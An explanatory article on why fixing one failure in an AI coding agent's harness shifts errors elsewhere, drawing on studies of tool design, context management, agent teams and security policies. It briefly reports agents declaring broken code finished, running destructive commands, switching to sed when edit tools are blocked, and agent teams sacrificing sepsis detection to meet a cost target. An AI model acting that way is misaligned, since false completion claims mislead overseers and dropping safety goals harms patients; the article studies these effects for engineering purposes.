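# When fixing one AI agent failure shifts errors elsewhere

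## How agents fail, and why a fix can shift the errors

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. For instance, a coding agent receives a bug report and a copy of a software project. It searches and opens files, changes a few lines, runs the tests and stops when it concludes that the bug is fixed. The model only reads and writes text. Everything around it is the harness: the system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the task), the tools, the permissions, the rules for what stays in the model's context window as the work gets longer, and the control loop that calls the model again after each tool result. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the usual shorthand, "Agent = Model + Harness". Some developers call the harness a "scaffold", while others use that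 word only for the prompts and tool descriptions.

Developers who build on someone else's model can rarely retrain it, so they fix the agent by changing the harness. These changes can have large effects. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one harness on three coding benchmarks and found that task success differed between them, even with the same model weights. Because the harness affects results, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together.

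A trajectory is the full record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results in one attempt at a task. A failure mode is a named way of failing, such as a malformed edit, a timeout or a wrong solution, and one trajectory can contain several. In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) labelled 310 trajectories of an agent that diagnoses outages in computer systems. They counted 2.6 failure modes per failed trajectory for the strongest of three models and 5.3 for the weakest. A mitigation is a change a developer makes to reduce one failure mode, called the targeted failure.

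### A coding agent that cannot edit its files

One example is a coding agent whose file edits keep failing. Its editing tool is of the most common kind, in which the model supplies a passage of old text and its replacement, and the tool swaps them if it finds the old passage exactly once. The model has to reproduce every character of the old passage, including indentation. *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) lists the usual failures: the tool cannot find the old string, finds it in several places, or receives a new string identical to the old one and changes nothing. Sometimes the agent tries several edits in a row on the same file and all of them fail. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) classes such failed edits as recoverable, since the agent can read the error message and try again. Agents do not always recover, though, and *SCOPE* (2025) reports over 70 cases in which an agent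 misused a tool although the error message listed the valid usage.

How much damage failed edits do depends on the model and the edit format. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon* (2026), the developer @_can1357 tested sixteen models with three editing tools on 180 small bugs planted in the code of React, a library for web interfaces. One tool was the patch format that OpenAI's coding agent Codex uses. Models from other companies handled it badly, and 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Another tool, written by the developer, tags each line with a short code so that the model can point to a line instead of retyping it. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 6.7% of the tasks with the patch format and 68.3% with the developer's tool. The bugs were mechanical and the tool's author designed the test, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about ordinary programming work.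 The result does show that edit failures can hide nearly all of a model's other strengths and weaknesses.

A developer who reads such trajectories can choose from many fixes. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) collected fixes that open-source projects had merged into their harnesses: parsers that tolerate loosely worded answers, stronger wording in prompts, guards that stop endless loops, and checks that a tool exists before the harness calls it. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, Osmani describes the habit of adding a separate fix for each observed failure. For example, if the agent runs a destructive command, the developer adds a hook that blocks the command. If the agent declares broken code finished, the developer feeds it the output of a type checker.

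### Error shift, exposed failures and induced failures

Suppose the mitigation makes malformed edits rare. If other failures or costs grow as a result, the fix has produced an error shift. Practitioners often complain about this. Anthropic warns of teams for whom "fixing one failure creates others", and Sebin and colleagues warn of prompt changes that "solve one problem only to create another". Both are reporting experience, and neither gives a count.

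Costs belong in the definition because they can change a lot even when the success rate barely changes. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three harnesses and found up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Tokens are the units of text that a model processes and its user pays for. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points.

Other failures can become more common because the mitigation exposes them or because it induces them. An exposed failure was hidden before because the targeted failure stopped the agent from getting that far. For example, the coding agent can now change the file but writes the wrong fix, which it would also have written before if the edit had gone through. An induced failure is one that the mitigation itself causes. If the developer made the editing tool accept near matches, for example, the tool might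 now alter the wrong one of two similar functions without any error message.

A task that failed before a mitigation and succeeds after it is a recovery, and the reverse is a disruption. Some recoveries and disruptions happen by chance and would also have appeared in a rerun, where the same agent repeats the same tasks with nothing changed. A task that passes in one run and fails in another is called a flip. An agent that solves a task half the time will flip on it in half of all pairs of runs, and an agent that solves it 90% of the time will still flip in 18% of pairs.

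### A two-stage example

A numerical example can show the difference between exposure and induction. Suppose the coding agent must get an edit into the file in stage 1, and the edit must solve the problem in stage 2. Stage 1 fails in 40% of runs, and stage 2 fails in 30% of the runs that reach it. Out of 100 runs, 60 reach stage 2, 18 fail there and 42 succeed.

A new editing tool then cuts stage 1 failures to 10%. The table shows the result both when the tool doesn't affect stage 2 and when it makes the agent worse at stage 2.

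| Out of 100 runs | Before the fix | After, stage 2 unchanged | After, stage 2 worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail at stage 1 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Reach stage 2 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Failure rate among those | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Fail at stage 2 | 18 | 27 | 36 |
| Succeed | 42 | 63 | 54 |

If stage 2 is unchanged, wrong solutions rise from 18 to 27 although the agent is no worse at solving problems, and those 9 extra failures are exposed. If the tool also raises the stage 2 failure rate to 40%, wrong solutions reach 36, and the additional 9 are induced.

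The same split works for any figures. Write *p* for the failure rate at stage 1 and *q* for the rate at stage 2 among the runs that reach it, with *p′* and *q′* for the rates after the fix. The share of all runs that fail at stage 2 is (1 − *p*)*q*, and its change is

(*p* − *p′*)*q* + (1 − *p′*)(*q′* − *q*).

In this example, the left term counts exposed failures (0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09) and the right term counts induced failures (0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09). The right term includes all runs that now reach stage 2 because the worse rate affects all of them.

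Exposure alone cannot lower the success rate. Every exposed failure comes from a run that would have failed anyway, so at worst the fix rescues no runs and makes some of them longer and more expensive. Induced failures can lower the success rate, but only if they are common. In the example, the stage 2 failure rate would have to rise from 30% to above 53% before the agent solved fewer tasks than it did before the fix. A developer who watches only the success rate sees it rise from 42% to 54% and may never learn that the new tool is also causing failures.

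The 40% rate could arise without the fix doing any harm. Suppose the 60 runs that always reached stage 2 still fail there at 30%, while the 30 rescued runs involve harder tasks and fail at 60%. Each group then has 18 failures, for a total of 36 out of 90, or 40%. These totals match the last column of the table exactly, even though the fix induced no failures. Telling these cases apart requires comparing outcomes task by task. A transition table does this by counting how many tasks went from each outcome before the change to each outcome after it.

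Real agents have more than two stages, but researchers sort their failures in roughly this way. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in business software, divided 176 failed trials by how far the agent had got. Only 5.7% ended in code that would not build. In 47.7% the agent edited the wrong file or the wrong part of the right one, and in 44.3% it reached the right place but wrote the wrong fix. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that in 64–69% of the failures of five capable models, the agent edited the right functions but wrote the wrong fix. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) likewise found that mechanical tool errors were relatively rare but, unlike *BC-Bench*, found few pure failures to locate the fault.

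A better editing tool may therefore expose few further errors when a capable model already works in a harness that suits it. The effect should be larger for weaker models, which have more editing failures according to *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, and for any model working in a format it handles badly.

### Competing risks

Statisticians call this situation competing risks. A subject can have any of several outcomes, and whichever happens first prevents the others. A treatment that makes one outcome rarer leaves more subjects exposed to the rest, so the totals for those outcomes can rise even if the treatment has no direct effect on them.

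*Competing risks and the clinical community* (Koller, Raatz and colleagues, 2011) illustrates this with an imaginary drug trial. Patients die either of the disease under study or of something else, and without treatment the disease kills at twice the rate of all other causes together. One treatment halves the death rate from the disease and leaves the rate from other causes unchanged. By the paper's formula, the share of patients who eventually die of other causes rises from a third to a half. Another treatment cuts the disease rate by 40% and the other rate by 20%, but the share dying of other causes still rises, from a third to 40%. Similarly, a mitigation that makes an agent slightly better at stage 2 may still leave more stage 2 failures than before.

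The trial separates two quantities that a failure count tends to mix up. The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which an event occurs among subjects still at risk of it, and the cumulative incidence is the share of all subjects who experience it. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling* (Nouri, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2020), a study of men with HIV, explains that an event's cumulative incidence can grow directly, when its own hazard rises, or indirectly, when the hazards of competing events fall. Induced failures correspond to the direct path and exposed failures to the indirect one.

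Medical research also shows why it is hard to predict what a fix will uncover. Koller and colleagues point out that estimating how long people would live without lung cancer requires specifying how it was removed. An anti-smoking campaign would also reduce heart disease, but a new chemotherapy would not. Standard estimates assume that causes of death are independent, and researchers cannot test that assumption with the data. Likewise, we cannot tell from a log of failed edits how often those runs would have reached a wrong solution if the edits had succeeded. That may depend on whether the fix helps the agent read the file more carefully or only tolerates its typing errors.

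### What might cause induced failures

Induced failures need a special explanation, unlike exposure. The candidates below are hypotheses, each with some support, and they differ in where they imply the new failures should appear.

One possibility is that the agent still pursues its goal, but by a harder method. If a harness blocks an unreliable edit tool, a coding agent can still change files from the command line, for instance with sed, a program that replaces text in bulk. *AgentLens* (2026) found unstable editing in 11 of 32 reviews of coding sessions, including bulk replacements and sed commands that corrupted code. This damage supports the hypothesis only if the agent used sed because another tool was blocked or failing. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, describes a milder case, in which an agent has to copy certain lines from a long file. A reading tool does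 this directly. Writing a Python program also works, but it uses far more tokens and brings "more opportunities for failure". If this hypothesis is right, the new failures should occur when the agent uses the substitute method, and the trajectory should show the agent switching to that method after the fix blocked the usual one.

A different explanation comes from older systems made of several trained models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captions photographs. One component lists words for what is in the picture, a language model builds candidate sentences from those words, and a ranking component picks the best sentence. The researchers paid people to correct one component's output at a time, then ran the rest of the system. Some corrections made captions worse, an effect they call non-monotonic error. As one reason,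 they suggest that later components may have adapted to suppress the mistakes of earlier ones, so a correct input can make their output worse. Their own example, though, looks more like a weakness of the language model than a learned compensation for another component's error. When the wrong word "computer" was removed from the list for a photograph of a teddy bear in glasses, the language model gave such a bear a low probability and wrote about a person.

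*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) defines the idea more strictly. A self-defeating improvement replaces one model with a better one but makes some downstream model perform worse, even after the downstream model is retrained on the new input. In one of the paper's constructed cases, an upstream model predicts points on a plane and a downstream model separates them into two classes with a straight line. The improved predictions are closer to the truth, but a straight line no longer separates the classes well. In another, two upstream models make opposite errors, and correcting one of them makes the combined result worse. Wu and colleagues also produced the effect in a realistic detector of cars and pedestrians.

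These systems have several models, but an agent usually has only one, so any adaptation would have to occur between the model and its harness. Osmani asserts that this happens because companies train their models inside a particular harness. In the test by @_can1357, other companies' models had trouble with the Codex patch format, which is consistent with Osmani's claim, but unfamiliarity with the format would explain it just as well. If models do adapt to their harness, the same mitigation should help one model and harm another, and retuning the prompt or retraining the model should recover at least part of the loss.

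A correction may also disturb a run that was going well. Sebin and colleagues recommend detectors for repeated tool calls, but they also found repeated steps in more than 90% of the successful runs of one model, Kimi-K2. An agent waiting for a server to recover often has good reason to check the same reading twice. A detector that can't distinguish such checks from a true loop would interrupt good runs as well as stuck ones. Even a small interruption could seriously harm a Kimi-K2 run, because the model strayed from its task in roughly a quarter of its failed runs, often after a minor tool error led it to debug its own scripts. This kind of harm should fall on tasks that the agent solved before the fix, and should shrink if the correction is triggered only in runs already in trouble.

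The last and simplest candidate explanation is that fixes use up steps, time or context, and the agent then runs out. Roig read 900 trajectories from a benchmark that allows 20 rounds per task and one tool call per round. In a task that requires many folders and files, too many failed calls can leave too few rounds to finish. A mitigation that makes the agent reread a file before each edit, or check its work after each one, uses up the same limited rounds. Timeouts and unfinished work should then rise, and a higher limit should make them fall again. A good fix can also free resources for the rest of the task. In the test by @_can1357, one model's output shrank by 61% once it stopped retrying failed edits.

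These causes can act together. An agent that takes a harder route also uses more steps, and raising the step limit would then remove only some of the harm.

### The opposing view: fixes that add up

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *The Architecture of Errors*. They argue that no finite list of fixes can make language models reliable at everything, but that a system in one fixed setting, such as contract review or code repair, fails in a small number of recurring ways, which they call clusters. In their view, each fix acts on its own cluster, and the failures that remain belong to other clusters. They also argue that the effects of fixes at different layers of a system approximately add up, so a team can assemble its library of fixes "module-by-module, in any order". On this account, a rise in other failures would mostly be a rise in their share of the total, because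 fixing one cluster leaves fewer failures overall.

Some of their cases are very strong. Constrained decoding eliminates format errors because it blocks every token that would break the required format. Letting a model run Python removes arithmetic errors. They also cite a debugging benchmark in which feedback from running the code helped with syntax errors but not logic errors, as expected of a fix that acts on one cluster of errors.

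The paper contains no experiments of its own. It draws on about 60 published results, and its core is 28 citations that give figures for an error before and after a fix. Most of these figures measure only the error the fix targeted. For the errors that remained, the paper tends to give proportions. In one study of school mathematics problems, calculation errors went from 30% of failures to none, and the remaining failures were 62% faulty reasoning and 36% misunderstanding. These proportions don't show whether the number of reasoning errors rose, fell or stayed the same. The paper's mathematical model, in its general form, has a fix remove between none and all of each failure mode, so a fix in the model can never make another mode worse. Because the model excludes induced failures by assumption, it provides no evidence against them.

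The claim that fixes add up rests on three cited papers. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gets its large gains from redundancy and consensus, with many agents voting on each step, and Arbuzov and colleagues concede that this does not directly show that different fixes add up. Shang and colleagues report gains larger than the sum of the parts for agents built from interchangeable modules. Le reports that instructions interfere with each other when they share a prompt. The discussion of additivity includes no figures for two different fixes measured separately and then together.

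The gains from separate fixes do not always sum to the gain from combining them. In the two-stage example, the new editing tool alone brings 21 more successes per 100 runs, and a separate fix that cuts the stage 2 failure rate from 30% to 10% would bring 12. Together they bring 39, more than the sum of 33, although neither fix touches the other's stage. In the captioning study, which measured such gains, 57.8% of captions were satisfactory at the start. Correcting the three components one at a time added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, and correcting all of them added 29.1, close to the sum of 27.5. Nushi and colleagues still saw slight declines among captions that had been satisfactory at the start, so fixes can spoil individual cases even when their gains add up.

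There is little direct evidence for agents, and Arbuzov and colleagues list agentic workflows among the settings where their framework is untested. *AgentCheck* (2026) offers a partial test. It injects faults into an agent's tool calls and reruns the same suite with different mitigations. Retrying failed calls helped with faults in tool execution. Handling data formats raised the score on one fault from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10. All the mitigations together raised it to 7 in 10, but scores on three related faults barely improved and the score on a data theft test stayed at 7 in 10. This supports the claim that fixes are selective. However, if a fix had made some other failure a few percentage points more common, scores out of ten would not have shown it.

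## Experiments that change the agent's tools or harness

"SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering" (2024) argues that language models need tools built for them. It tests a coding agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, and compares purpose-built commands for searching, viewing and editing files with a plain Linux shell. The agent's success rate was 10.7 percentage points higher with the purpose-built commands.

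A later agent from the same project, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only bash, the standard shell. Yet it solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports that people have checked. Models improved a great deal between the earlier agent's result and this one, so comparing the two reveals little about how much the tools matter now. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) points out that nobody had tested the rival approaches in one harness with the same model.

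The effect of changing an agent's tools seems to depend on the model. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with parts they could switch on and off. They ran four models on SWE-bench Verified, once with tools for reading, searching and editing files and once with bash alone.

| Tasks solved | Bash only | With file tools |
|---|---|---|
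| Nemotron-3 30B | 10.2% | 25.2% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 69.4% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 45.4% | 68.6% |

The file tools more than doubled the smallest model's success, but the largest model did slightly better without them, at about half the cost. The tools also came with safeguards, such as a syntax check after each edit, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the commands and the safeguards.

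### Longer commands in place of a removed tool

Yang and colleagues tested two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, with three tool sets. The first was the agent's default tools, the second was bash with some read-only browsing tools, and the third was a single tool called execute_code, which runs Python and shell commands in a session that keeps earlier results in memory. With each tool set, each agent made three attempts at each of 93 computation tasks, such as data processing and numerical problems, and 100 bug fixes from SWE-bench.

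The table compares execute_code with the cheaper of the other two tool sets, which was bash for computation and the default tools for bug fixes.

| Tasks | Agent | Pass rate | Cost | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | no change | −24.6% | −2.9% |
| Computation | Codex | +2.5 points | −6.7% (not significant) | −2.7% |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | −1.7 points | +14.4% (not significant) | +39.9% |
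| Bug fixes | Codex | +0.3 points | −19.9% | −0.7% |

None of the changes in pass rate was statistically significant. But when Claude Code fixed bugs with execute_code, its output grew by 39.9%. It had to write a Python script for every edit, while its default tools let it replace text directly.

Output tended to grow more on tasks where the scripts added more edit text, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.488. Some correlation is expected, because the edit text is part of the output. Splitting the tasks by patch size gives cleaner evidence. Claude Code wrote 2,650 extra tokens per task in the half with smaller patches and 6,378 in the half with larger ones.

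The extra cost came mostly from tasks that Claude Code failed. On the 49 bugs that it usually fixed with all three tool sets, execute_code cost only 4.1% more, although output was still 44.2% higher. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest of the extra cost to long runs on bugs that the agent couldn't fix with any tool set. Neither cost difference is statistically significant, so the evidence for longer output is much stronger than the evidence for higher cost.

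On Codex, the same restriction made bug fixes 19.9% cheaper. Codex put several operations into one script, making 17.1 tool calls per run instead of 22.9, and its scripts printed less unneeded text. With bash alone, however, it cost 4.8% more than with its default tools. So the saving came from what execute_code made possible, not simply from having fewer tools. The restriction on Codex was only an instruction in the prompt, but in one audited batch of runs, Codex explicitly used the patch tool just 4 times with execute_code, compared with 344 times with the default tools.

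A steady pass rate can hide recoveries and disruptions that cancel out. Few could have occurred here, because each agent had the same majority result with all three tool sets on 91 of the 100 bugs.

Yang and colleagues counted passes, tokens and dollars, but not failure modes. Their experiment supports part of the hypothesis that an agent without its usual tool turns to a harder method, since the scripts Claude Code used as a substitute took more writing. It doesn't show whether those scripts broke more often or damaged more code.

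Writing code doesn't always take more output, either. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) compared six tool designs that give a model roughly the same abilities. One offers only bash. Four add something to bash: structured tools for searching, viewing and editing files, a search tool that accepts plain-language questions, a list for tracking hypotheses, or a scratchpad. The sixth replaces bash with Python. Each of three models attempted 65 bug reports ten times with each design, for a total of 11,700 trajectories.

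Success rates were similar across the designs, but the numbers of steps and tokens differed. Replacing bash with Python cut the average run from 80 steps to 55 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 77 to 46 with Qwen3Coder-30B and from 65 to 47 with Kimi K2.5. The headline savings are 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens. Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a third less, while Claude Code in the other experiment wrote more. The editing method that Python replaced may explain some of this difference. With bash, Sonnet 4.5 often wasted effort by rewriting a whole file several times before testing it, whereas Claude Code already had an efficient way to edit.

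### Fewer broken edits, more wrong targets

Xu and colleagues also measured how reliably each agent could repeat a success. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, their measure, pass^k, is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The measure is strict. An agent that succeeds in nine of ten runs scores only 0.1 at *k* = 9.

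Only the structured tools raised this measure for all three models. At *k* = 9, Qwen3Coder-30B rose from 0.020 with bash to 0.094 with structured tools, a 4.7-fold gain. Kimi K2.5 rose from 0.266 to 0.280 and Sonnet 4.5 from 0.252 to 0.283. With 30 runs per task instead of 10, Qwen's gain was closer to threefold. Python saved the most steps but made Qwen, the weakest model, less dependable, lowering its score at *k* = 5 from 0.046 to 0.016.

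To explain the gain from structured tools, Xu and colleagues counted errors by kind. These are Qwen's averages per run:

| Error | Bash only | With structured tools |
|---|---|---|
| Edit that leaves the program broken | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| Malformed command | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Wrong target, such as a file that doesn't exist | 0.52 | 0.97 |

The structured tools almost eliminated the two kinds of error they should prevent, but wrong-target errors nearly doubled. The tools were still worth having, because total errors fell from about 3.1 to 1.2 per run. However, Qwen's runs were also a third shorter with these tools, so wrong-target errors per step nearly tripled.

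Xu and colleagues suggest that the structured tools check their inputs more strictly, so mistakes that bash let through now produce an error message. If so, Qwen chose wrong targets as often as before, and the harness caught more of them. Malformed commands may also have hidden some wrong targets in the bash runs, because such a command can fail before the shell looks for the file it names. Or the tools might have caused some of the errors by requiring an exact path where a looser shell search would have worked. Averages per run can't separate these explanations, but checking the bash runs for unreported wrong targets could.

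The structured tools also changed how many input tokens the models processed. Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.5 tend to combine several operations in one bash command. With a separate tool for each operation, they took more steps and processed about 20% more input tokens. Qwen, which combined fewer operations and made more errors to begin with, processed 32% fewer input tokens.

Plain-language search helped the agents find relevant files but also led them to more irrelevant ones. Xu and colleagues counted a file as relevant if at least three successful runs with each tool design had read it. Plain-language search raised the share of relevant files that an agent read by about a tenth for each model, including from 57.8% to 64.3% for Sonnet 4.5. The share of irrelevant files among those it read also rose, from 8% to 18% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 6% to 16% for Kimi K2.5. The agents' final patches changed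 much less than their reading did. A developer who adds such a tool because the agent misses important files may therefore find that it misses fewer of them but solves no more tasks, and has more irrelevant text to sort through.

### Failures that appear later in the task

Fan and colleagues provide a more direct view of exposure. They had a language model label each failed bug fix by the earliest stage that went wrong. Human annotators agreed with at least 87.5% of its labels in each part of a sample of 50. The paper gives shares of failed runs. Converted into approximate counts out of 500 tasks, they look like this:

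| Outcome | Nemotron 30B, bash | Nemotron 30B, file tools | Mistral, bash | Mistral, file tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't find the right file | 344 | 211 | 113 | 25 |
| Didn't find the right lines | 41 | 34 | 25 | 26 |
| Wrote the wrong patch | 60 | 121 | 124 | 95 |
| Failed at verification | 4 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Solved | 51 | 126 | 227 | 343 |

Adding file tools to Nemotron-3 30B doubled the number of wrong patches, from 60 to 121, because more runs reached the patch-writing stage. With bash, about 115 runs reached this stage and 52% of them failed there. With the file tools, about 255 runs reached it and 47% failed. By the formula for the two-stage example, the additional runs reaching this stage added about 74 wrong patches, and the lower failure rate removed about 13.

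Mistral behaved differently. The file tools helped it find the right file and lowered its failure rate at the patch stage, so wrong patches fell from 124 to 95. However, wrong patches rose from 45% to 60% of its failures. The shares alone would suggest that errors had shifted to the patch stage, even though the number of wrong patches had fallen.

Changes to context management had an even larger effect. With a context window of only 32,000 tokens, an average of 78.7% of runs on SWE-bench Verified across the four models ended because they overflowed the window. Fan and colleagues tested several remedies, such as deleting old tool results or summarising earlier work. All of them eliminated overflow, but the average success rate rose by only 35.7 points. Other failures must therefore have grown by 43 points, from about 11% of runs to 54%.

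Most of this growth probably comes from exposure. The longer runs went through the same phases of work in much the same proportions, then reached stages that the shorter runs never did. The additional work was expensive. For Nemotron-3 550B, combining deletion with summarising raised success from 6.4% to 55.6% and the cost per task from $0.26 to $1.45.

A planning tool, which keeps a to-do list in front of the model, had different effects on weak and strong models. It nearly doubled the success rate of Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%, and again more runs reached the patch stage and failed there. For Nemotron-3 550B, it cut costs by about 30%, mainly because the model spent fewer steps checking its work after an edit. Wrong patches rose from about 93 to 111, which might be because the model checked less. But the success rate fell by only two points, which wasn't a significant difference,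 and Fan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so rerunning the same setting might have produced a similar change.

### Failure profiles of whole harnesses

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models in three harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, and sorted the failures into categories. It reports that each harness has a "fingerprint", a pattern of failures that appears with both models. Failed runs in Goose mostly stopped without declaring the task finished. Those in OpenHands more often declared a wrong solution finished or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode more often ran out of time.

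Some of these differences come from how failures were labeled. OpenCode had no turn limit, so none of its failures could count as reaching it. A failure counted as a wrong solution declared finished only if the harness recorded a signal that the agent was done. Goose and OpenCode had no failures of this kind, but that could also be because they don't send such a signal. The paper interprets Goose's profile as an agent honestly giving up, but the label shows only that the run ended without the signal.

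Merging the categories that depend most on the harness gives a fairer comparison. The table pools both models, for 100 runs per harness.

| Outcome | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | 47 | 46 |
| Stopped without a correct solution | 35 | 31 | 18 |
| Ran out of time or turns, or crashed | 23 | 20 | 34 |
| Infrastructure error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The difference between Goose and OpenCode nearly disappears, but OpenHands still stands out. It solved about as many tasks as OpenCode, but more of its failures came from hitting a limit or crashing, and fewer came from stopping with a wrong or missing solution. Harnesses with similar success rates can therefore fail in different ways. However, each model attempted each task only once per harness, and the harnesses differ in many ways, so this comparison can't identify which component caused the difference.

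### When one agent becomes a team

Some developers split a large job among several agents, which changes the harness even if the model stays the same. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. The manager divided the job into eight parts, and the programmers couldn't message each other.

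In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. On the test set, catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could meet both goals.

Teams of agents sacrificed the safety of more patients than single agents did, catching a smaller share of sepsis cases. The share fell by 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but by only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between team and single agent of the five models, at 3 points. The harm from working in a team therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

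The trajectories suggest that no agent on the team took charge of the whole program. Another model read them and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. With Mythos Preview, the team did all three less often than the single agent. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team, but the difference was 3.9 points after adjusting statistically for these behaviours. The labelling model had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely only on quoted evidence. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

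Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the whole program's safety. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team.

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the two goals and a few behaviours, not a full set of failure modes. Their comparison also differs from a normal test of a fix, because the team of agents wasn't meant to fix any particular failure. But it shows that dividing the work can cause a failure that the same model largely avoids when working alone, and that better coordination can largely remove that failure.

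### Repairs that left other failures alone

Some harness changes have little effect because agents hardly use them. Xu and colleagues tested a hypothesis list and a scratchpad, and neither made much difference. Most runs recorded at most one hypothesis, and the scratchpad mostly repeated reasoning that the models would have written anyway. Fan and colleagues gave models a tool for recovering deleted tool results, but in more than half of the settings no model called it. Compared with deletion alone, the recovery tool improved success in 15 settings, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in 3.

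*AgentCheck* reports a repair that worked without visible side effects, in which an agent running Llama 3.3 70B retried failed tool calls. Out of ten scenarios for each kind of fault, retries raised the number passed from 3 to 10 for timeouts, from 5 to 10 for server errors and from 3 to 10 for denied permissions. The other 90 scenarios covered changed data formats, bad data and security attacks, and the agent passed 61 of them both with and without retries. Among these, the number passed for each kind of fault changed by at most one.

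AgentCheck makes those repairs look easier than they would be in practice, because it corrupts only one tool response and the tool works when the agent retries. A real server that denies permission will usually deny it again. Each scenario also contains only one fault, and the agent passes or fails on how it handles that fault. If a retry rescued a run that later failed for an unrelated reason, the score might not reflect the later failure. The test is therefore good at detecting whether a fix harms the handling of other known faults, but poor at detecting later failures that the fix exposes.

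With retries alone, the agent passed all ten timeout scenarios, but with every mitigation switched on it passed only six. The mitigations may have interfered with each other, in which case their effects don't simply add up, but the drop could also be chance. AgentCheck reports two sets of results for the same Llama agent with no mitigation, and they differ by as many as three passes out of ten on a single kind of fault, nearly as much as the drop of four.

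## Experiments that restrict what the agent may do

When Yang and colleagues took tools away from two coding agents, the agents found other ways to work and passed about as many tasks as before. They could still do anything that a shell command or Python script can do. A company that runs agents on its own computers often restricts much more, including which websites a program can reach, which files it can change, and whether it has administrator rights. Such limits follow the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the rights its job requires.

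A restriction on what an agent may do targets a harmful act, such as leaking a password or deleting the wrong folder. It applies to every run, including the majority that would never have included that act, so its side effects can be far more common than the failure it prevents.

### Terminal tasks under three security policies

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects with Boundary-Bench, software that adds security policies to an existing benchmark. They tested twelve models, each paired with one harness, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, which covers programming and system administration from the command line. Each pair attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 runs in total.

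Under the open policy, the agent had administrator rights and could reach any website and change any file. The "non-root" policy took away only the administrator rights. The strictest policy also limited the network to 205 approved domains and made most of the file system read-only. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so when it blocked an action, they saw only an ordinary error message from the operating system.

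A strict policy can make a task impossible, so Davidovich and colleagues looked for a permitted solution to each task. The benchmark's reference solution still worked for 50 tasks, and they wrote new solutions for another 32. The remaining seven had no permitted solution, in most cases because the task requires writing to a place that the policy makes read-only. The table shows the results for the 82 solvable tasks, with 2,952 runs per policy.

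| Policy | Success | Timeout | Wrong solution | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 2.6% |
| Strictest | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% | 2.7% |

All twelve pairs solved fewer tasks under the strictest policy than under the open one. Exposing existing failures cannot by itself lower a success rate, so the restrictions must have caused new ones. Losing administrator rights accounted for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. Adding the network and file limits caused more timeouts but no more wrong solutions.

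The tiny rise in early stops may understate how often agents give up when a policy blocks them, because the category is narrow. A failed run counts as an early stop only if it is among the fastest tenth of runs on that task, and as a timeout only if it uses at least 95% of the allowed time. Nearly every other failed run counts as a wrong solution, including one in which the agent works for half the allowed time and then correctly reports that it can't finish. Some of the added "wrong solutions" may therefore be honest reports of failure.

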